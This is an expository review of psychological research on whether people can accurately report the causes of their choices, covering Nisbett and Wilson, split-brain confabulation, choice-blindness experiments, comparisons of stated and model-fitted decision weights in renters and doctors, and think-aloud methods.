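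In 1980, the psychologist Peter White claimed to refute Nisbett and Wilson, arguing that people report causes more accurately when they remember the events of the process. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reports that neither a reanalysis of his data nor a new experiment with 51 undergraduates supported this. These results weaken one argument for introspective access, though an experiment of that size could easily miss a modest benefit of memory.

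### Explaining an act whose cause one did not see

With some patients, an experimenter can get much closer to knowing what caused a single act. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibers joining the two halves of the brain. After this operation, a picture shown briefly to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech.

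Gazzaniga and LeDoux (1978), in *The Integrated Mind*, describe a test of a split-brain patient, P.S. They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken, and his left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls, pointed to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the chicken went with the claw, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

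The hemisphere that gave this explanation had not seen the snow. It could see the left hand pointing to a shovel, as anyone else in the room could, and P.S. gave a reason that fitted rather than saying he didn't know. His case shows that a person can explain an act fluently, and apparently sincerely, with no information about its cause and without sensing that they lack it.

The split-brain experiments don't show that healthy people often lack access to the causes of their actions. Healthy people's hemispheres are still connected, so what one hemisphere sees is normally available for speech. The people who judged the stockings could see which pair was on the right, though they may not have noticed that its position had affected their choice. There are also few split-brain patients, and they had lived with severe epilepsy before the surgery. Their explanations do make Nisbett and Wilson's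 theory more believable as an account of what people can do when they lack access.

### Were the shoppers wrong?

Newell and Shanks propose four criteria for a fair test of what people are aware of. The test should be reliable, meaning that it isn't distorted by things that had no effect on the behavior, such as a wish to please the experimenter. It should be relevant, covering only information that influenced the behavior. It should also be immediate, so that people don't forget, and sensitive, with the reminders people need to retrieve what they know.

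The stocking study does well on immediacy, because the interviewer asked for reasons as soon as people announced a choice. It probably does reasonably well on sensitivity too, assuming the stockings were still in view. It does less well on reliability, because, as Nisbett and Wilson admit, people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. That would explain the worried glances, but it doesn't explain as well why nobody mentioned position when the interviewer simply asked why they had chosen a pair.

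In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), Adair and Spinner extend the point about reliability to the whole body of evidence. They argue that the evidence doesn't hold up once demand characteristics, the cues from which people infer what answer an experimenter expects, are analyzed. When an experimenter apologizes for a noise and asks whether it affected people's ratings, "yes" is a natural answer. An observer who reads about the experiment may pick up the same cue. If so, the agreement between observers and participants is weak evidence of how either group arrived at its answer.

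Newell and Shanks's main objection to the stocking study, borrowed from Smith and Miller, is that it fails on relevance. People usually look at a row of goods one at a time, from left to right, and Wilson and Nisbett confirmed that they did so here. Suppose a shopper prefers each new pair to the last one as long as it seems no worse. If none of the four pairs seems worse than the one before it, she ends up with the right-most pair, having compared only quality. On this view, position affected only the order in which she looked, so she is correct when she says that she chose by quality and denies that she chose by position.

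This explanation is possible, and Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar, that a shopper habitually holds off choosing until she has seen everything. But nobody asked the participants how they had compared the stockings. If everyone had followed the rule strictly and seen no difference between the pairs, everyone would have picked the last one, but not everyone did. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, also found a preference for the right among people taking chopsticks from three bins in a campus cafeteria, where careful comparison seems unlikely. That preference may have a different cause, but it makes it harder to assume that the shoppers must have been comparing quality.

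Even if Newell and Shanks are right about the rule, the shopper's answer is only partly correct. "Quality" describes what she was judging by, but it can't explain why she took this pair and not the identical one beside it. On their account, she took it because her rule favored the later pair in a tie, which she may not know. A shopper who says her pair is sheerer than the others is also wrong about the stockings, a separate mistake from any about her reasons.

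*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics have mistaken the causes of a decision process for the process itself. A shopper might be aware of comparing two pairs of stockings and settling on one without knowing what made the comparison come out as it did. The article also objects that sceptics treat reasoning about a past choice, or looking back on it, as introspection. This objection limits what the stocking study can show, since the interviewer asked only after the choice. Nisbett and Wilson similarly accept that their studies can't prove people would never be accurate if they were interrupted during the process and told to pay attention to it.

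But the distinction doesn't justify the practice Nisbett and Wilson warned against. A researcher who asks customers why they bought something usually wants to know what caused the purchase. If the order of the goods on the table helped cause the purchase, customers who truthfully describe how they compared the goods will leave that out.

Newell and Shanks argue that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas of decision making they review. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that research hasn't established an intelligent unconscious that makes significant decisions for people, but warn against concluding that unconscious influences don't exist. The stocking study fits this more moderate view. It suggests that the arrangement of the goods affected shoppers' choices in a way they didn't report, but gives no reason to think that anything clever was going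 on outside their awareness.

### Influences and reasons

The influences people failed to mention in these experiments were mostly ones they wouldn't have counted as reasons, such as a pair of stockings being on the right, or having memorized "ocean-moon" before naming Tide. People who explain a choice usually give the considerations in its favor, so they are likely to omit such influences even if they describe their deliberations truthfully. The evidence for these omissions is good because they occurred in several tasks and the experimenters controlled the influence.

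The evidence that people misreport the reasons they did consider is much weaker. Nisbett and Wilson had no evidence about what a shopper had compared, so they could not show that she was wrong to say she had compared the stockings for sheerness. They came closest to showing such an error with an experiment in which students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm, and in the other he was cold and intolerant. Students who saw the cold version rated his accent, appearance and mannerisms as more irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings and said that these traits had made them dislike him.

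Nisbett and Wilson say that these students had cause and effect exactly backwards. This is partly right for the group, since the teacher's manner did change how students rated his accent. But the rest of the claim is unproven. The accent was the same in both versions, so the experiment couldn't show whether it also made the students like him less. The experimenters would have had to vary the accent as well to test that.

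The film and novel experiments did vary something people later named as an influence, and many people were wrong about it. But they were accepting a suggestion from the experimenter rather than volunteering a reason they remembered weighing. A better test would vary the considerations people say they use and ask about them while the decision is fresh. Newell and Shanks describe such a test by Lagnado and colleagues, in which people made a series of predictions from several cues and, after each prediction, rated how much they had relied on each cue. Their ratings agreed well with how much each cue actually influenced their predictions.

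## Choice blindness: explaining a choice one did not make

The experiments with stockings, hints and word pairs showed people leaving out an influence on their behavior, but could seldom show that the reasons people did give were wrong. A group at Lund University in Sweden found a way to do this. The researchers let people choose between two things, secretly gave them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. Any reason people gave for choosing it had to be wrong, because they had chosen the other one. The researchers needed to know only which option each person had picked, not what had caused the choice.

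Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter also asked for reasons immediately after the choice. People knew this would happen, but not when. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the chosen face for the rejected one.

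People remarked on only 46 of the 354 swaps at once, or 13%. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) added what people said in interviews after the experiment and put the total at no more than 26% in a follow-up article, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair, and those with unlimited time noticed more swaps. The researchers called the effect choice blindness, a failure to notice that the outcome of a choice is not the one intended.

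People who missed a swap usually explained the choice anyway, and some of their reasons fitted only the face they had been handed. One person who had chosen a dark-haired woman said, "I chose her because I love blondes".

The question came within seconds, so Ericsson and Simon's objection that people had time to forget has less force here than against some earlier experiments. But the participants were also looking at a face, and describing what is attractive about it is easier than remembering what one was thinking a moment ago. The question "Why did you choose her?" doesn't prevent people from describing the face instead.

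### Comparing real and swapped reasons

The method also collects reasons from the same people for choices they made and choices they didn't. Johansson and colleagues expected the two kinds of reasons to differ greatly. A person explaining a real choice could draw on what they had thought while making it, whereas a person explaining a swapped one would have to invent reasons, and might hesitate, give less detail or sound less enthusiastic. In the 2005 experiment, raters who didn't know which reports were which scored them for emotion, detail and certainty, and the scores for the two kinds did not differ.

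Raters might miss something, so the researchers collected a new set of reports for the 2006 article. Eighty people chose one face from each of 15 pairs, with four seconds per pair, and explained six of their choices, three of which had been swapped. They noticed 27.5% of the swaps. After removing those reports and some poor recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. In half of the experiment, the experimenter asked the same brief question as before, and people answered in about 20 words. In the other half, the experimenter nodded and asked follow-up questions for up to a minute, and people said about 97 words.

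Johansson and colleagues then compared the reports on more than 30 measures. They counted phrases such as "perhaps" and "I think", along with pauses and laughter, as signs of uncertainty. They counted nouns to measure detail, and positive and negative adjectives to measure emotion. They also compared the use of pronouns, which had helped other researchers detect lies, and measured the complexity of the language in several ways, in case inventing reasons took extra effort.

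Only two differences reached statistical significance, both in the longer reports. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words in explanations of real choices and 7.8% in explanations of swapped ones. Positive adjectives made up 4.7% in explanations of real choices and 3.7% in explanations of swapped ones. Neither difference appeared in the short reports or in the reports from 2005. With this many comparisons, two or three would be expected to reach significance by chance. The measures could detect some differences, since the same reports yielded more than twenty significant ones between men and women.

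This similarity is some evidence that people also construct their reasons for real choices. If they remembered those reasons and only invented reasons for swapped choices, the two kinds of report should differ. The reports should sound alike if people answer in both cases by looking at the face and saying what is appealing about it. On that view, a person who chose the blonde and says it was for her hair arrives at this reason in the same way as the person who didn't choose her.

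But similar wording can't prove a similar origin. Johansson and colleagues mention that software trained to distinguish lies from truthful statements by their wording is right only about 60 to 65% of the time, and that untrained people do little better than chance. If lies are this hard to distinguish from the truth even though liars know they are inventing, it would be surprising if people who sincerely believed their inventions were easier to detect.

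People also have lasting tastes. Someone who likes large eyes may look for them in every pair of faces, and may mention them whichever face the experimenter hands over. The same reason would then be true of a real choice but false of a swapped one. To find out whether a reason for a real choice is true, an experimenter would need separate evidence of what caused the choice, which the card trick doesn't provide. The trick shows that people can give a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make, but not how often they invent reasons when nothing has been swapped.

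### Reasons that still fit the original choice

Participants might also be describing their original choice in both cases, without noticing that the face had changed. Johansson and colleagues call this interpretation strained, because the reasons often match the face shown so well. But it is hard to rule out for vaguer reasons such as "nice eyes", which may apply to both women in a pair.

An experiment on pensions made it easier to tell which choice people were describing. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, asked 98 people in Ireland to divide an imaginary pension contribution among three to six funds for each of five fictional companies. Participants then saw each portfolio on a screen and explained why they had picked each fund. The experimenters had replaced one fund in the second portfolio with a similar one, and one fund in the fourth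 with a much more or much less risky one.

People detected 24.5% of the similar replacements and 33.8% of the dissimilar ones. The session ended as soon as someone noticed a replacement, so the 24 people who caught the similar one, which came first, never saw the dissimilar one. If all of them would have caught it, the rate for dissimilar replacements rises to 50%, and the overall rate rises from 28.5% to 37.2%.

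McLaughlin and Somerville had independent raters sort the 115 explanations people gave when they hadn't noticed that their chosen fund had been replaced. In 62% of them, people described the fund they had originally chosen. One participant, whose safe European bond fund had been replaced with a biotechnology fund, said the fund was based on European government bonds and very safe. In another 20%, people gave reasons that contradicted their original choice, such as praising the Asian economic boom after choosing the same kind of European fund. The rest were too vague to classify or gave no real reason.

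The raters agreed only moderately, and they had instructions to assign doubtful cases to the original choice, so 62% may be too high. Even so, many of these people seem to have remembered the fund they wanted without checking that it was in the portfolio on the screen. They may have been right about why they had chosen it, even though they were wrong about the portfolio. Participants in the face experiments had a whole photograph to look at rather than one line in a list, and may have been more likely to describe what they saw. Still, counting every explanation of a swapped choice as an invention would exaggerate how often people invent reasons.

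### Whether the choice has to matter

In a commentary published with the 2006 article, Moore and Haggard accepted that people confabulated reasons but doubted that this extends far beyond the experiment, because few people care much which of two strangers is prettier. A participant who gets the wrong photograph can either conclude that their action failed or find a reason to be satisfied with the result, and the second is easier when little is at stake. Moore and Haggard proposed testing moral decisions, which they expected to be more resistant to the effect. They also suspected that some participants noticed the swap but didn't like to say so.

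In their commentary, Moore and Haggard distinguish knowing why one acted from knowing that one is acting. When surgeons electrically stimulated a region of the brain involved in movement, patients reported an urge to make a particular movement, and at higher currents they made it. Moore and Haggard take this as evidence that the experience of being about to act comes from the processes that produce the action, rather than from a story people tell afterwards. But they think people work out their reasons for acting, such as why they bought flowers, in much the same way as they work out why a tree fell down. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's theory, so Moore and Haggard concede a good deal about reasons while defending people's knowledge of their own actions.

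In reply, the Lund researchers said that their results suggest only that people's reports on some decisions may sometimes be confabulated. They would have preferred to find clear differences between the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices, because these could have served as markers of confabulation. Without such differences, they still had to test the broader idea that reasons for real choices also contain a lot of confabulation. In response to the suspicion that participants had noticed the swaps and kept quiet, they pointed to how surprised many were to learn of the trick. In the 2005 experiment, 84% of those who reported no swaps said, when asked, that they would notice if someone switched their choices.

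Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) also ran the experiment in a supermarket, in *Magic at the marketplace*. They asked 180 shoppers to taste two jams and smell two teas, and to choose their favorite from each pair. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider inside, with a different product in each half. For either the jam or the tea, the experimenter turned both jars over while putting them back on the table, so shoppers got the other product when they sampled their favorite again and explained their choice.

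Shoppers objected at once to 14.4% of the jam swaps and 13.8% of the tea swaps. The totals rise to 33.3% and 32.2% if we include shoppers who later claimed to have noticed or who said the second sample tasted or smelled different. Shoppers detected more swaps when the two products were less alike, but still fewer than half with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam or mango and aniseed tea. Those who missed a swap could tell the products apart. They rated the two samples as easy to distinguish, and were as confident in their choice as shoppers whose samples had not been swapped.

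Hall and colleagues told half of the shoppers that they could take home the product they chose, expecting this to make them more attentive. The offer made no difference to detection for jam. For tea, the detection rate was 19.6% among shoppers expecting a gift and 46.3% among the others. The researchers suggest that the gift may have made people less willing to complain, or that people without a gift claimed to have noticed more than they had. They favor the second explanation. Under either explanation, the number of swaps people report noticing depends partly on how willing they are to say they noticed.

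### Noticing and saying nothing

This is the central objection in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), which describes two experiments that looked for people who notice a swap and don't mention it. In the first, 41 people chose between color photographs on a computer, picking the one they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. On eight of 30 trials, the computer swapped the picture and displayed it for five seconds before asking for an explanation. Meanwhile, an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. At the end, the experimenters revealed the trick, handed over a sheet with all the pairs, and asked which ones had been swapped.

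Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps when they happened. They later identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, and seldom picked a pair that had not been swapped. They could have done this without noticing anything at the time, by remembering which picture they preferred and which one they had explained, then inferring the swap once they knew about the trick. But before the experimenters revealed anything, 30 of the 41 had already said that their selections had changed. Ten people never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Other participants blamed the computer or thought they had pressed the wrong key.

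Eight of the ten who stayed silent said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. They knew they hadn't chosen that picture and were going along with what they took to be the task, so they were not confabulating. A transcript of their reasons would look like evidence of choice blindness, because the wording might not show what they knew.

The second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as the Lund group had. Participants mentioned 60% of the swaps at once but later identified only 20 of the 68 they hadn't mentioned, or 29%. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, and participants later identified only 53% of even the swaps they had mentioned. They also wrongly picked about 9% of the pairs that had not been swapped. If they remembered silently noticed swaps as well as those they mentioned, and picked missed swaps only as often as unswapped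 pairs, they must have silently noticed a little under half of the 68. Both assumptions are rough, but the estimate suggests that participants noticed many of the unmentioned swaps and kept quiet, and missed many others.

Pupils widened more after swaps than after unswapped choices, even when people hadn't mentioned the swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* treats this as further evidence that people noticed the swaps. An earlier eye-tracking study by Pärnamets and colleagues found the same widening and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. Pupil size alone can't show which explanation is right, since a brain might register a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it. The memory results support awareness for the color photographs, where people identified nearly all the swaps, but support it much less for faces.

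Detection varied widely, as the table shows. The last column counts later claims to have noticed a swap. The jam and tea figures also include remarks that a sample had changed, and the 2025 figures include swaps that people picked out from the sheet.

| Experiment | Noticed at once | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, card trick (2005) | 13% | 26% |
| Jam (2010) | 14% | 33% |
| Tea (2010) | 14% | 32% |
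| Pension funds (2013) | 25% | 28.5–37% |
| Color photographs, on screen (2025) | 56% | 92% |
| Faces, on screen (2025) | 60% | 72% |

People spoke up far more often at a computer than when an experimenter handed them a card or a jar. At a computer, they have an obvious explanation for seeing the wrong picture and can mention it without accusing anyone. When they are holding a card they have apparently just picked, they have to suspect either the experimenter or their own memory. They may keep quiet out of politeness, or they may conclude that they misremembered and come to believe they chose the face on the card, in which case the reasons they give for choosing it are sincere.

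Some evidence suggests that people come to believe they made the choice they are explaining. In *From change blindness to choice blindness* (2008), Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom replaced the faces and abstract patterns people had chosen with others, and later tested their memory of what they had chosen. People often remembered the substitute as their own choice. If they had noticed the swap and kept quiet, they should have remembered the original, unless they had changed their minds in the meantime.

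### What helps people notice

In both experiments from 2025, people were more likely to mention a swap if they had been confident in their choice. With faces, they were also more likely to mention it if the two faces differed in attractiveness. A chance to win a voucher made no detectable difference. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also cites a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps, and others in which people more often caught changes to their answers on subjects they felt strongly about. The Lund group later reported choice blindness for moral attitudes, as Moore and Haggard had asked them to test, so people can miss swaps even on important matters. But the effect is strongest when people have only a slight preference, and they may have few reasons for a slight preference to report.

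People are also more likely to notice the swap if someone first helps them describe how they made their choice. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) found this in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, which repeated the experiment with faces. For some choices, an interviewer guided participants through such a description before they saw the swapped photograph. The researchers conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes with the right help.

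The improvement in detection is easier to accept than this conclusion. Describing a choice at length means dwelling on the chosen face and putting its features into words, which should make a swap easier to notice. Noticing a swap requires people to remember which face they chose, but not to know why they chose it, so a guided participant might detect every swap and still be wrong about what attracted them to the original face.

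None of these tasks required a compiled skill, so the experiments can't show whether practice makes explanations less accurate. The card trick would also be hard to adapt to experts, because it works only if people miss the swap, and they tend to notice it when the options are familiar and they are sure of their choice. A chess player, for example, would probably notice if someone changed their move while they were away from the board.

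## Comparing stated reasons with fitted choice models

A long series of choices can provide separate evidence of what a person's real choices depended on, which the card trick could not. If someone takes the larger of two homes 95 times out of 100, whatever else the homes offer, their choices probably depend mainly on size. If they say they chose mainly by the kitchen, they are probably wrong.

### Turning choices into weights

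The method describes each option as a list of attributes and gives each attribute a weight for how much it counts. In the simplest version, a person multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds up the results to get the option's value, *V*:

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x*₁ is how much of the first attribute the option has, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w*₁ is that attribute's weight, from −1 to 1. A negative weight means the person avoids the attribute. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.7, the kitchen 0.6 and the garden 0. The largest home available, with the worst kitchen, has a value of 0.7. A medium-sized home with the best kitchen has a value of 0.35 + 0.6 = 0.95, so the renter should usually prefer it.

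People aren't perfectly consistent, so the usual models turn the difference in value into a probability. The chance of choosing home A over home B is

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*V*ᴬ − *V*ᴮ)))

where *β* is how reliably the person takes the option they value more. If *β* is 0, they choose at random. If it is 4, this renter takes the medium-sized home about 73% of the time. A computer then searches for the weights that best account for the choices the person made. When people give ratings rather than choices, researchers find the weights by regression, a standard technique for estimating how much each attribute contributes to a score.

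The person also rates how much each attribute counted. If the renter's ratings are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 and the fitted weights are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.0, the correlation is about 0.95 and the mean error is 0.10. These measures reflect different mistakes. If the renter had halved every rating, the correlation would be the same, but the mean error would be 0.23.

Because the weights belong to one person, this method avoids a weakness of the experiment with the job applicant, in which group averages could hide what had influenced each reader. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes the method as comparing two attempts to recover a model of the person, one by statistics and one by asking. Its weakness is that when the two disagree, the fault may lie in the statistics or the questions rather than in the person's self-knowledge.

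### Choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, applied the method in five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In the first three studies, 723 people each made 100 choices between imaginary homes to rent or between real films. Those who chose films had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby, and people had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it afterwards. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) examines a similar question in language models.

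People then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The table shows how closely their ratings matched the fitted weights, averaged over participants.

| Measure | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, everyone | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| Correlation, without people who used a single attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| Correlation, three highest-weighted attributes only | .71 | .80 | .42 |
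| Mean error, everyone | .13 | .12 | .21 |

The second row matters because people who use a single attribute can get a correlation near 1 just by naming it. About half the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute, as did 15% in the study of films. The third row deals with the possibility that people scored well only because they knew which attributes they had ignored. Accuracy falls somewhat in both rows, but people still knew a good deal about the attributes they had used.

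Some people did worse than chance, however, and none of the traits the researchers measured, including how much insight people thought they had, predicted who would do well. Morris and colleagues excluded about a fifth of the people they recruited for these studies, mostly for signs of inattention or misunderstanding. But they excluded some for giving incoherent answers about which values of an attribute they preferred. This removed some people with poor reports and may have raised the averages a little.

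People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Morris and colleagues considered three shortcuts: going by one attribute, treating every attribute considered as equally important, and looking only at which option is better on each attribute, ignoring by how much. These shortcuts, their possible combinations and the full weighted sum make six methods. After reading a description of each shortcut, 35% and 36% of people in the studies of homes correctly identified their whole method, as did 47% in the study of films. Guessing would give about 17%. The fitting procedure identified the correct method for more than 80% of simulated choosers, so its errors can't explain most of the mismatches.

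### What an outsider could infer

The last two studies tested whether people needed introspective access to do this well. Each of 421 observers saw all 100 choices one original participant had made, pressed the same buttons, and answered the same questions about that person. Unlike the choosers, they earned a bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was still lower than the choosers', at about .63 versus .80 for homes and about .32 versus .57 for films. Choosers were also 24 to 35% more likely to name the right method, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

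This is a much better observer control than the one-line questions in the job applicant experiment, because the observers had the same choices to learn from. The choosers probably didn't just apply common ideas about homes and films or draw conclusions from watching themselves choose. But they may have relied on knowledge of their own tastes. Someone who knows before the first choice that they would hate a small home can truthfully say that size mattered, without observing anything about how they chose.

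Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled their chooser demographically. Neither check is decisive, since two women of the same age and race may want very different kitchens, and a person can know that they like space without having rented many homes. It would help to ask people for their weights before they start, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed for stockbrokers. Morris and colleagues suggest using something people wouldn't expect, such as a subtle visual cue, to change how they choose, and then testing whether they can report the change.

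Nisbett and Wilson could attribute much of the choosers' advantage to knowledge of mental contents, such as a renter's intention to choose by size. The findings are harder to reconcile with many researchers' apparent belief that people know little about how they choose. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was .44, and only three predicted .80, the highest answer given. Senior faculty were the furthest off, at .32. Yet the scientists predicted, on average, that 36% of people would identify their whole method, which was almost exactly right.

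### Why earlier studies found less self-knowledge

Morris and colleagues think earlier studies underestimated people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone uses the full weighted sum. Only 40% of their own participants did. Suppose a renter just counts the attributes on which each home is better. A slightly larger home then gets as much credit for its size as a much larger one. A formula based on the actual sizes will describe this renter's choices badly, and the renter's truthful report may look like a mistake.

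Some older studies support this argument. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968), two stockbrokers rated the growth prospects of stocks from 11 factors, and for both, the effect of one factor often depended on the others. A weighted sum leaves out these interactions. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* compared predictions from people's stated weights with predictions from fitted weights. The two agreed closely for people whose stated policy was essentially a weighted sum, but much less closely for people whose stated policies were more complicated.

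Fitting a model to too few choices can also make people look ignorant of themselves. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people each make 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, and reports that the stated and inferred rankings matched at the top for only 12.9% of them. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100 choices to measure one person's weights and method of choosing accurately. When the two rankings differ after only 27 choices, the error may often be in the inferred one.

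It is less clear how much of the gap between old and new results these faults explain. Morris and colleagues say that their findings about weights hold up under other analyses. Their participants also chose by personal preference, whereas much of the earlier work studied professionals, who may answer questions about their judgment differently.

### What doctors say they consider

Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues (1983), in *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. II*, studied two rheumatologists who judged disease activity in real patients and written cases. A model with three clinical variables accounted for over 94% of the variation in their judgments, but it differed markedly from the doctors' own accounts of how they made them. The fit is so close that the model can hardly have omitted much that affected the judgments, but it may still give weight to the wrong variable, because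 signs of illness tend to occur together. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, explains that such overlap makes it hard to tell how much each piece of information counts.

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, avoided most of this overlap by using invented patients. They gave 35 family doctors around Plymouth, England, 130 cases, each with 13 pieces of information in nearly random combinations. For each case, the doctors marked how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. An interviewer then asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how much each piece of information had influenced their decisions. For each piece of information listed, the table shows how many doctors' decisions it had a statistically significant influence on, in either direction,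 and how many doctors said it had influenced them.

| Information about the patient | Influenced decisions (of 33 doctors) | Doctors who said it did (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 31 | 34 |
| Diabetes | 22 | 31 |
| Attitude to treatment | 16 | 27 |
| Smoking | 14 | 30 |
| High blood pressure | 8 | 32 |
| Family history of heart disease | 7 | 31 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 6 | 28 |

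Doctors were usually right when they said that a factor had made no difference, but when they said they had used one, they might not have. They also gave diabetes and family history the same median rating, 7 out of 10, though the average fitted weight was 0.15 for diabetes and 0.06 for family history.

The contrast is probably less stark than it looks in the table. A small influence may not be statistically significant in 130 cases, so some doctors who said they had used family history may have used it slightly. The doctors also answered an interviewer in person, and few would want to say they had ignored a patient's high blood pressure. But these explanations don't easily account for the equal ratings of diabetes and family history. Evans and colleagues suggest that doctors know which risk factors are medically relevant but find it too hard to weigh them all in each decision.

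In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a thesis on family doctors that covers this task and several others, Harries (1995) found that about four of the 12 or 13 pieces of information influenced the average doctor. The match between what doctors said and what they did was moderate. They agreed with one another more in their stated policies than in their decisions, as one would expect if they drew their accounts partly from the same medical knowledge. Harries also tested whether linear modeling had made their self-knowledge look worse than it was, and rejected this explanation. So the argument of Morris and colleagues, though plausible for renters, doesn't seem to apply to the doctors.

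In one of Harries's studies, doctors saw only the information they chose to reveal for each patient. Their stated policies were closer to what they looked at than to what affected their decisions. A doctor may check every patient's family history but seldom let it change the prescription. That doctor's statement "I consider family history" is a true content report, but anyone who takes it as an account of what determined the prescription will be misled.

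### Experience and recognition

These results don't show whether experience makes people better or worse at describing their own decisions. People choosing imaginary homes described their decisions well and experienced doctors did not, but the doctors had more information to weigh, gave ratings instead of choices, and answered different questions. The family doctors in the 1995 study were between 31 and 55 years old, and Evans and colleagues don't report whether the older ones described their decisions better or worse. Morris and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and experience, but people who have rented a few homes have had much less practice than doctors who have worked for twenty years.

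Training may still affect what people report without affecting their introspective access. Medical school teaches doctors which risk factors ought to matter, so they can cite those factors even if they didn't use them. A renter who cares mostly about the kitchen has no comparable training and less reason to claim interest in the other eight attributes.

Rating scales may also be a poor way to find out what someone knows. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, argue that judges can pick out their own policy from a set better than they can state it. Someone may struggle to rate the importance of size from 0 to 100, yet see at once that a policy giving size almost no weight can't be theirs. Recognition is an imperfect test too, because a person may identify their policy by one unusual feature when they couldn't have supplied its other weights.

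The evidence for hidden self-knowledge is weaker among doctors. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own policies from among their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones fitted to their decisions, so a doctor who failed to recognize the fitted policy may have had trouble with the recognition task itself. But Harries considered and rejected the idea that doctors know their policies and merely can't state them.

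### Influences that are not on the list

A table of attributes helps people explain their choices by showing them what to consider as they choose and giving them terms for reporting it. Morris and colleagues point out that few real choices are presented this way, and that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when the attribute isn't stated explicitly. The task was also new to the participants and had low stakes, so the weights they used may differ from those they would use to choose a real home. But written cases are not always misleading. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I*, assessments of paper patients correlated at .90 with assessments of the same patients seen in person.

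The comparison also covers only the influences the researcher chose to list. In the stocking study, people missed the effect of position, which would not have appeared on a list of a stocking's qualities. Morris and colleagues randomized which home appeared on which side and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. This was sensible for measuring the weights, but it meant that no one could score lower for being unaware of a strong preference for one side. A person could report all nine weights correctly and still be unaware of something else that affected many of their choices.

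*Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a plan for a study of treatment decisions, notes that a linear model can predict a doctor's judgments accurately without showing what the doctor was thinking. One doctor may check for diabetes first and stop there if the patient has it, while another reads everything before deciding, yet the weights fitted to their judgments could be similar. Fitting a model therefore can't detect a step that an expert leaves out of an explanation. Morris and colleagues suggest having people think aloud as they choose, which might reveal some of these steps if speaking doesn't change how they choose.

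## Thinking aloud compared with working in silence

To find out whether speaking changes how people do a task, researchers compare people who think aloud with people who work in silence. Ericsson and Simon predict that saying their thoughts aloud may slow people down but won't otherwise change how they do the task, whereas explaining their thoughts may change it.

### The procedure

The prediction holds only for people who follow an instruction to voice their thoughts without planning or explaining them. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) told students, "Whatever crosses your mind as you work on the problems should be said aloud," and told them not to plan what to say or look for ideas that sounded good. A script for testing a railway website, in the University of Edinburgh's *Human Computer Interaction*, instructs people not to explain what they are saying and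 adds, "Just act as if you were alone, speaking to yourself." Someone who follows these instructions has less reason to turn their thoughts into an account for a listener.

Most people find thinking aloud odd at first, so they practice. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, took most of their warm-up tasks from Ericsson and Simon. Participants multiplied 11 by 12, worked out how many windows a friend's home has, named 20 animals, and took a pen apart and put it back together. Counting the windows gave them practice at talking while picturing something.

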